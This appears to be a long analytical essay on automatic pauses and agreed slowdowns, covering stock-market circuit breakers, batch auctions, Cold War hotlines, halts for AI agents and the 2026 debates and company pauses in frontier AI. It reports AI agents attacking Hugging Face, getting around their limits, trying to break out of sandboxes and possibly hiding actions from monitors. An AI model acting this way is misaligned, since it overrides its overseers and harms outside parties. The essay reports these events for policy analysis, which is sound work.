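MacAskill and Moorhouse claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions will still limit good decisions, even with superintelligent advisers. The 1962 records support this only in part, because much of the six days went on things other than deliberation. Pilots waited for clouds to clear, commanders prepared forces, and the president gave campaign speeches so that reporters wouldn't suspect a crisis. Officials also needed time to reach Latin American governments, whose votes they wanted for the blockade. Thinking and preparation overlapped, so saving time on one would not always have brought the decision forward.

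AI could probably have saved the advisers much of the work on estimates, drafts and legal arguments. It might also have pointed out on the first evening that a strike could follow a blockade, a point the group didn't accept until Friday. The argument that AI advice can't replace extra time is stronger for the changes in what people were willing to do. Robert Kennedy heard the Pearl Harbor comparison on Tuesday and was making it himself by Thursday. An AI could have put the comparison to him more clearly, but it is hard to say how much sooner he would have been persuaded, or whether he should have been.

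Human thinking also slows decisions down only while people insist on making them themselves. Competition gives people a reason to let an AI decide, and this seems safe if the AI predicts their values well. A leader who does this no longer has to wait for human thought, but never finds out what a few more days of it would have changed.

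## Automatic pauses and speed limits for markets and AI agents

Stock exchanges can slow trading in two ways that don't rely on anyone's judgment in the moment. A *halt* stops trading for a time so that people can find out what is going on. A *speed limit* lets trading continue but removes the reward for being first, so nobody has to hurry. Researchers have begun to propose both for AI agents.

### Halting a whole market

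A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts activity automatically when some measure, such as a share index, crosses a set threshold. US exchanges adopted one for the whole share market in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones fell 22.6% in a day. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Neither 15-minute halt can happen twice in a day or start after 3:25 p.m.

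The exchanges arrived at these thresholds by trial and error. On 27 October 1997, a fall of only 4.5% stopped trading for half an hour. Prices dropped again when the market reopened, and 24 minutes later a second halt closed it for the day. The exchanges decided that their thresholds were too low and raised the first one to 10%. The flash crash of 2010 did not quite reach that level, so they lowered the threshold to 7%.

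The breaker next stopped trading in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its shares had begun trading.

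These figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges, the brokers' regulator FINRA and advisers from large trading firms. The group concluded that the halts seemed to calm the market and did no harm. Prices moved less from second to second after trading resumed, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the group's members run the market or trade in it, and nobody can observe what prices would have done without the halts.

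Even in this well-rehearsed system, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted its share-index futures by hand, after hearing about each breach on a conference call. That took about a minute, during which traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in total.

### The magnet effect

Investors can't sell during a halt, so some sell early as prices approach the threshold that triggers one. Their selling pushes prices closer to the threshold and makes a halt more likely. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of this *magnet effect* in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*.

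Suppose selling now means accepting a price 0.5% too low, while being stuck through a halt would be as bad as losing 2%. An investor should then sell if the chance of a halt is above 25%. Each sale raises that chance, so some investors who would otherwise have held on sell too.

Chen and his co-authors compared the model with trading in E-Mini futures from 2013 to 2020. They found that volatility and trading volume rose as prices neared the threshold, with volatility rising faster and faster, as Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. This fits the model but doesn't prove it, because falling markets tend to be volatile anyway.

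Studies of March 2020 disagree about whether the effect appeared. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group saw no sign of it, because the index kept falling after the halts and stopped at levels unrelated to the thresholds. That is weak evidence about what traders did before the halts. WFE, the exchanges' industry group, looked at the moments before the halts and found that traders tended to hold back. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility just after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen hardest. Four halts are too few to settle the question, and three of them came within six minutes of the opening.

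China's experience was much worse. Its circuit breaker halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It took effect on Monday 4 January 2016 and closed the market that day. On Thursday the first halt began at 9:42, according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016). Trading resumed at 9:57, and the market closed for the day at 9:58, according to a second HKEX notice. Most investors had concluded during the halt that they should sell before the next one.

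The regulator suspended the breaker from Friday. According to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, it denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but said it did more harm than good, and blamed a magnet effect. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the thresholds were too low and too close together. They were two percentage points apart, while the first two US thresholds were six apart. Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, later found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustments to news.

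Chen concludes that regulators should set wider thresholds in more volatile markets and look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on prices alone. He saw no obvious signs of disorder in March 2020 and suspects that the market would have coped without the halts. There is still little agreement on how to design circuit breakers well. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, call them "ill-understood and understudied".

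### How auctions remove the reward for being first

Most exchanges trade continuously, handling each order as it arrives, so a tiny head start can win the trade. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued that exchanges should instead hold *frequent batch auctions*, for example every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect all the orders from each interval, ignore which came first, and trade them at a single price.

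Suppose a dealer is offering 10,000 shares at $10.00 each when news raises their value to $10.05. One trader's order reaches the exchange three milliseconds after the news. A rival's order and the dealer's instruction to withdraw the offer each take four milliseconds. Under continuous trading, the faster trader buys all the shares and gains $500, while the rival gets nothing. Both traders have a reason to spend heavily on saving another millisecond.

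With an auction every 100 milliseconds, the faster trader benefits only if an auction falls in the one millisecond between the two arrivals, which happens about once in 100 cases. In the other 99, both orders go into the same auction, and the dealer has already withdrawn the offer. Even if the dealer had been too slow, the two traders would have had to bid against each other, raising the price to about $10.05.

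| Type of trading | Chance that a one-millisecond lead matters | Average value of the lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous | 100% | $500 |
| Auction every 100 milliseconds | 1% | At most $5 |
| Auction every second | 0.1% | At most 50 cents |

More generally, a lead of *d* matters in a fraction *d*/*T* of cases when auctions are *T* apart.

A tenth of a second is too short to help a board of directors, but the formula also works for longer intervals. Suppose lithium suppliers collected buyers' offers and opened them all together once a week. If one firm's AI bids within a minute and another firm's managers take five hours to decide, the delay would make the slower firm miss an auction only about 3% of the time. This shrinks the first-mover advantage in the payoff table without slowing down anyone's AI. It works only if suppliers refuse private deals between auctions, since the faster firm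 could regain its whole head start by signing one.

Exchanges have also tried *speed bumps*, or short, deliberate delays. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, partly by sending them through 38 miles of coiled cable. The delay alone doesn't remove the reward for being first, because a trader who was a millisecond ahead stays a millisecond ahead. Its main benefit is that IEX can update certain customers' orders when prices change elsewhere, before a faster trader can take advantage of the old price. SEC economist Edwin Hu studied IEX's first months as a full exchange in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (2018) and found no sign that the delay had harmed trading.

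A delay can give an advantage to traders who are exempt from it. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most orders by one to three milliseconds but let some traders avoid the delay. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017) that the exempt traders profited and that trading costs rose across the wider market.

### When a pause gives people time to think

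Extending the decision-window arithmetic shows when a pause helps. Let *r* be the time left before an event takes effect when the pause begins, *h* the length of the pause, and *P* the time that the process around the decision will still take. If the pause stops the event as well as the people, then

time for thought = *r* + *h* − *P*

If the event carries on regardless, *h* drops out and they have only *r* − *P*.

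At 9:30, the battery maker has half an hour left, but its process will take another hour. A 24-hour pause that also stops the rival's offers from expiring gives the managers 23 and a half hours to think, on top of the hour for the process. If the pause applies only to their own AI, they are still half an hour short.

A pause therefore has to meet four conditions to restore deliberation:

- Someone can impose it on everyone whose moves matter.
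- It starts while people can still change the outcome.
- The situation holds still until it ends.
- People can get the information they need in that time, and have a real choice to make when they have it.

The weekend after Silicon Valley Bank's failure met all four conditions for the authorities deciding what to do about its depositors, though it came too late to save the bank. The five-second trading halt in 2010 did not meet the last condition, but it may still have stopped the chain reaction.

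Proposals for AI agents meet different conditions:

| Proposal | Applies to everyone who matters? | Starts in time? | Situation holds still? | Information and a choice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay on large deals | If a platform or law requires it | Yes, because it needs no trigger | Yes, if rivals face it too | Yes, if others can see the pending deal |
| Human approval above a set value | Only one firm's agents, unless a law or platform requires it | Yes, for that firm's own deals | No, rivals can continue | Yes, but perhaps with little time |
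| Shared stop rule | Yes, within one platform | If it reacts to early signs | Within the platform | Yes, if the halt lasts long enough |
| Monitor that halts an agent and calls a person | Only the agents it monitors | If it recognises the problem | No, outside events continue | If the alert is clear |

### Limits on what agents can spend or sign

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on a market, so that providers, regulators and other agents have time to respond. If every lithium contract above a certain size took effect two days after publication, the second firm's managers would have two days to respond. A delay on an unpublished contract would only give the firms that signed it time to reconsider.

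The report also suggests cancellation periods for high-value commitments. These help after a deal is made, but Reid and colleagues note that people can contest it only at human speed.

Limits on the *number* of transactions do less to protect thinking time. *Beyond the Sum* (2025), which advocates opening markets to AI agents, says payment services typically accept only 100 requests a minute, too few for software working at machine speed. But that limit still allows 6,000 requests an hour. The two AIs that bid up lithium by 2% a minute would have stayed far below it, as would a firm that needed ten contracts to corner the market.

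*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) instead proposes giving agents more economic power only as they pass tests of competence and reliability. It leaves the pass marks to later experiments, since marks set too low would let unsafe agents through and marks set too high would hold back useful trade. The tests could keep incompetent agents away from large sums, but a capable, obedient agent would pass and then act as quickly as before.

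Reid and colleagues also recommend that a person approve any irreversible or high-value commitment. How many people this takes depends on the value limit. If a firm's agents make 100,000 transactions a day and 1% are above the limit, reviewing each of those for ten minutes would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If the limit were higher and only 0.1% exceeded it, two people could nearly manage. The agents might also split a large purchase into many small ones that fall below the limit, unless the firm limits the total as well.

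In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues warn that a highly capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve its actions. Corrigible agents wouldn't do so on purpose, but they could still produce more requests than people can read. A pause or speed limit protects deliberation best when a marketplace or a law imposes it on both competing parties.

### Who can stop everyone's agents?

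Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose circuit breakers for a market of AI agents kept largely separate from the open internet and real financial systems. A breaker might react to a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or to one group taking over a shared resource. It would first slow particular agents down or make their transactions more expensive, and in the worst case pause all non-essential activity. The system would then trigger an analysis and resume full operation only after the problem had been identified and, if necessary, contained.

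A pause that could last until people understood what had happened would suit deliberation better than a fixed 15 minutes. But it would be difficult to keep everyone inside the market. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation controls, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and the open internet, which has no central authority. An organisation can stop its own agents, and a shared marketplace can stop its members' agents. But if two battery makers' AIs deal with suppliers by email, they are on the open internet, where nobody could impose the pause.

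Someone also has to notice the problem in time. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes several tiers of oversight operating at machine speed. Fast software could stop the agents to give people time to decide what to do next, but people would have to trust the software to act at the right moment.

Real-time monitoring of individual agents follows the same division of labour. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that flag unusual behaviour and either halt the agent or call a person. It recommends the strongest monitoring where the stakes are high, the action is hard to reverse, and the agent has many tools. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly adjusted monitor may miss serious failures or send operators too many alerts. If the alert that OpenAI's staff received before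 the Hugging Face attack had also halted the evaluation, it would have resumed only if they decided to restart it.

### A simulated halt on AI traders

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested automatic halts on AI traders in a simulated market. They repeatedly asked three language models what they would do with shares they held after various price changes and news reports. They then simulated markets with up to 800 agents that bought and sold as often as the models had in their answers.

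With 400 agents, a fake headline about an SEC investigation made the price fall nearly 10%. US exchanges already pause trading in a stock if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average. This rule never paused trading in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the agents sold over about four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

Another rule worked much better. It froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, without waiting for a language model to respond. With this rule, the headline reduced the price by only 1.1%. Faster AI was not a substitute for the pause. In a separate test that began with a crash the agents had not caused, 400 agents based on one of the models deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3% when they decided every four minutes, and to 35.9% when they decided every minute.

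Nobody used the ten-minute freeze to think. It worked because the simulation included other traders who knew what the share was really worth and kept buying it below that price. Real markets in a panic may have few such buyers, and in 2010 many withdrew. The result is good evidence that a quick, simple rule can stop a chain reaction among AI agents, but only weak evidence that it would do so in a real crisis.

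Similar rules already apply to conventional trading software. The US requires brokers to block orders above preset limits, and the EU requires firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for AI trading agents, and none described a halt that could work without the language model.

### When the halt does the damage

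An automatic safeguard can easily backfire. In the same simulation, Wang and Saxena tried a rule that sold an agent's shares once its losses reached 3%, instead of stopping the agent from trading. Each sale pushed more agents past the limit, and in 400 of 450 runs the price fell by more than half. Even the successful freeze triggered when nothing was wrong, every 25 minutes on average with 400 agents based on Google's Gemini. People who receive false alarms that often may start to ignore them.

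A known threshold also creates a deadline. If a marketplace announced that it would freeze all lithium deals once 60% of supply was under contract, both battery makers would rush to sign before then, much as Chinese investors rushed to sell. A firm that had already secured its lithium might trigger the freeze on purpose to keep its rival out. For breakers that protect shared resources, Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the thresholds so agents can't game them, though agents might still infer them by watching when halts occur.

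Restarting is risky too, because everyone may rush to act at once. US exchanges reopen with an auction after a market-wide halt, so nobody gains from being first in the queue. A market for AI agents could reopen the same way.

Some agents should probably keep running during a system-wide pause. Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential activity, but owners would then have a reason to call their own agents essential. Choosing which agents to exempt is especially hard in cybersecurity. At Hugging Face, a general order to halt might have stopped only the defending agents, because the attacking ones were already getting around their limits.

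## Slowdowns agreed between rival states and companies

No one can halt two navies or two countries' AI companies at once, so rivals who want more time to decide have to agree to slow down. Rivals have sometimes done this, even during a crisis.

### The quarantine line of 1962

On the evening of 23 October 1962, the day before the US blockade of Cuba began, President Kennedy was with the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore. According to Robert Kennedy, the ambassador was worried that the Navy planned to stop Soviet ships 800 miles from Cuba, which would bring a confrontation within hours. He suggested giving the Soviets more time to analyse their position. The president telephoned McNamara and shortened the distance to 500 miles.

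The change gave Moscow more time, but it put American sailors at greater risk, because the Navy had chosen 800 miles to stay out of range of some of the MiG fighters in Cuba.

Moving the line from 800 to 500 miles might have given Moscow most of a day, since a freighter sailing at 15 knots takes 20 hours to cover 300 nautical miles. The ships nearest Cuba gained much less time. Robert Kennedy recalled that two of them were within a few miles of the 500-mile line just after ten on Wednesday morning, when the blockade took effect, and that the Navy expected to stop them before noon. At 15 knots they would have crossed the 800-mile mark on Tuesday afternoon, but even under the original plan the Navy could not have stopped them until the blockade began. The nearer line therefore delayed the interception by two hours at most. The Council on Foreign Relations, which repeats the story, concludes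 that moving the line only delayed the inevitable.

Even those two hours may not have mattered. The journalist Michael Dobbs later plotted the ships' positions and, according to the National Security Archive, found that those carrying missiles had already turned back by 24 October and were at least 500 nautical miles from the nearest American warship. The political scientist Graham Allison had argued in 1971 that the Navy never moved its ships as ordered. Robert Kennedy, whose memoir is the source of the story, also had a motive to make the president look wise. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* points out that he drafted the memoir to help his own campaign for president, and that his brother's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, edited it heavily.

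The timetable of the blockade probably gave Moscow more time than the position of the line did. The blockade began 39 hours after the president's Monday evening broadcast, and the missile ships seem to have turned round in that interval. A surprise air strike would have given Moscow no time.

### Hotlines, alert levels and human control

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried typed messages rather than speech so that each side could translate carefully.

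A hotline can give leaders more time to think before a fixed deadline, mainly by shortening the time they need to find out what the other side is doing. If leaders have 24 hours to respond and a message takes half an hour instead of 12 hours, they gain 11.5 hours to think. But if a missile will land in half an hour, they gain almost nothing unless someone answers at once. The line is cheap for both sides, and its main drawback is that an enemy can use it to lie. Even so, two governments that had just come close to nuclear war took nearly eight months to agree on it.

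Taking missiles off high alert gives leaders far more time to decide but requires a bigger concession. Suppose a country stores its warheads away from its missiles and needs 24 hours to make the missiles ready to fire. If its rival can see the preparations, the rival gets at least 24 and a half hours' warning of an attack instead of half an hour. The country can no longer fire those missiles before an incoming attack destroys them, so it needs submarines or other forces that would survive. In return, its rival has less reason to launch because of a false alarm.

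Opponents of such proposals worry that in a crisis, each side might fear that the other was putting its warheads back. If one side needed 20 hours to do this and the other 24, the faster side would have four hours in which only it could fire. Either side might therefore begin early, and the other would see this as preparation for an attack.

States have taken missiles off alert without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and several hundred older missiles off alert, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded with similar steps within days. Relations were unusually good at the time. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other. Either side could restore the old targets within minutes, so the agreement added very little time, which made it easier to accept.

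The conditions for a new agreement are poor. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody can win a nuclear war. Their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention alert levels or human control. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

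In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement reserves the decision for a person but doesn't give that person more time, so a president with four minutes to decide still has only four minutes. A country that honours it gives up the extra credibility of threatening automatic retaliation, and possibly the ability to strike back after an attack has killed its leaders. Neither country can easily check whether the other is honouring it.

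Presidents Donald Trump and Xi extended the idea to other weapons in November 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

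Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He thought commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people. Bessent's quoted remarks don't define "major" or set a minimum time for review, so an officer who approved each target after 20 seconds would presumably satisfy them.

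### A US and China channel for AI incidents

The nearest thing to a hotline for AI is also a US and Chinese project. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. By 11 November they planned to use it to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

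Governments can share only the information they have, and Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that AI companies in the United States and China don't yet supply what the channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main US federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no specialised body for AI safety.

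If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, Washington could not have warned Beijing for the first nine days, because OpenAI took that long from the start of the attack to realise that its own agents were responsible. The channel between the two governments would have been more useful to Beijing, which could have asked whether the attack was deliberate before deciding how to respond, though Washington would still have needed an answer from OpenAI.

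Like the 1963 hotline, the channel would shorten the time a government needs to understand an event. Each side would give up some secrecy, because a useful report might reveal what a new model can do or how an attacker got past its safeguards.

### The case for pacing AI

*Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop or deploy AI, so that people can keep up. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter supporting it. The letter refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). It called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI.

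On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar case in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. He hoped these measures would gain a year or two. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

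The embedded evaluators matter because a company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals have done the same. In the waiting game between two overseers, one of them sometimes had to be about 91% sure that the other would wait. A public promise is unlikely to make anyone that confident, but a report from an outsider who can see the rival's training runs might.

By the end of November the proposals were more specific. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Amodei suggested in a second essay that Congress require a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. The pause would matter more as AI got faster at building its successors. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if it had to wait 90 days before using each one to develop the next.

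| Time to build a new model | Generations a year without the wait | Generations a year with the wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 days | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 3.8 |

However fast model-building became, there would be at most about four generations a year, and people would have three months to study each one. These figures are illustrative and leave out what the company could do with its older models during the wait. According to UA.News' *Шість тижнів паузи й «стеля» для надрозуму* (2026), Amodei also wants to limit how fast AI improves itself, and considers "full" self-improvement, without human participation, dangerous.

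Much of the case for pacing concerns AI that might not obey, since safety researchers need time to test and repair systems. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman gave a reason that also applies to obedient AI. They argued that even if companies build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may be, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross the next threshold. The limits would keep the gap small enough for overseers to judge what their systems were doing.

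### The case against

Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Two months later, at the White House after the Shenzhen summit, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". He also told a Fox News correspondent that he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). If the winner takes everything, a promise to wait can't be relied on unless someone can enforce it.

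Bessent's argument is more about defence. He says attackers are using Chinese models, and that the United States is best protected if its own companies stay ahead. On this view, a slowdown that applied only to American companies would leave the country poorer and more exposed to attacks.

The larger the American lead, the less a pause would help China. A company six months ahead that stops for two weeks loses less than a tenth of its lead, but if it stops alone for a year, it ends up six months behind. Trump says that the United States is leading "by a lot", and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. If they are right, American companies could pause for longer than either man wants and still be ahead. The two men might answer that the lead is valuable because it is large.

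Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. The other pauses of 2026 partly support his view, because companies did stop work without waiting for their rivals. But these pauses were short, and a company can more easily accept a delay of a few weeks than the year or two Amodei hoped for. Two months later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are.

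David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. He thought it wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, so it could afford auditors. A law could exempt small models, but safety advocates worry about some of those too, because people can download and alter them.

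Other critics object to companies agreeing on a pace. In September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had broken competition law by agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, but if they win, companies couldn't bind one another to pause together. Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government mediate talks between companies about slowing down, or at least make them possible.

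Anthropic's rules show how strong the fear of rivals is. The company used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that unconditional pledge, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company with such a policy is least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is also when everyone has the least time to think.

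### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its summer pauses, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) covers OpenAI's September pause, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) covers Anthropic's winter delay. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks. Pre-training is the earlier, more expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

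| Company | When and how long | What stopped | What the company did meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | From 20 July, for varying periods | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | Moved the work to more isolated systems, one type at a time |
| OpenAI | Two weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses and monitored more of its work |
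| OpenAI | Still on hold on 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Ran smaller experiments to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards |
| Anthropic | Several weeks in the summer | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Worked on security and alignment |
| OpenAI | About 25 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Had AI agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access |
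| Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January | Pre-training of its next flagship model | Moved engineers to safety work and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities |

None of these pauses stopped everything. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in the summer, and Anthropic continued its smaller research projects in November, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the delay. The companies stopped much less than Christiano's Alice and Bob would have to, and the companies' rivals didn't have to stop.

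After July, OpenAI changed what staff should do when they run out of time to investigate an alert. Its monitoring system is supposed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and should stop the activity if they can't. In June, staff had received an alert but let the evaluation continue. This one-hour limit would have been short enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, provided the monitors had noticed it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

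After July, OpenAI kept a few internet connections for purposes such as logging and checking identities. During the September pause, its AI agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The pause led to OpenAI's decision to train its most advanced models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

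Outsiders can't be sure how well the repairs work. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but in October the two groups said they hadn't verified the fixes.

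OpenAI was responding in July and September to things its agents had already done, but no incident caused Anthropic's winter delay, which applies to a model the company hasn't trained yet. Amodei said Anthropic wanted a higher standard of safety and alignment before it trained the next generation of models.

### Time to repair or time to deliberate?

The pauses mostly gave companies time to repair their systems. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to stop and when to restart, and they restarted for technical reasons. OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October. During those 22 days, outsiders who hoped to settle a question before training resumed were already too late.

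The pauses were also too short for governments to get agreed controls in place. On 29 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies and officials later set deadlines for each company to hire an external auditor by 31 December, 93 days after the signing, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January, 124 days after. OpenAI's September pause lasted about a week, and Anthropic's winter delay may last six weeks.

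Those deadlines are for a voluntary accord that companies had already agreed to, and laws take longer. When Amodei published his second essay, 11 weeks after the first, Congress had passed none of the measures he wanted. The European Union's AI law took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. The year or two that Amodei hoped to gain might be enough for Congress to set up audits and a reporting system, but negotiating a treaty with China and finding ways to verify it could easily take longer.

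People outside the companies learned something from the disclosures that accompanied the pauses. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and in November one member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. But while OpenAI was paused, its competitors were free to train their own models, so people deciding how far AI development should go had no more time than before.

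A company could make a pause more useful to the public by announcing it in advance, publishing the conditions for ending it, and waiting for an outside body to confirm that it has met them. Anthropic has done some of this. It announced that it would resume pre-training in January, or later if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security, but it will judge that progress itself. Amodei has proposed giving the government the power to block training, which would let someone other than the company decide when it can start again.
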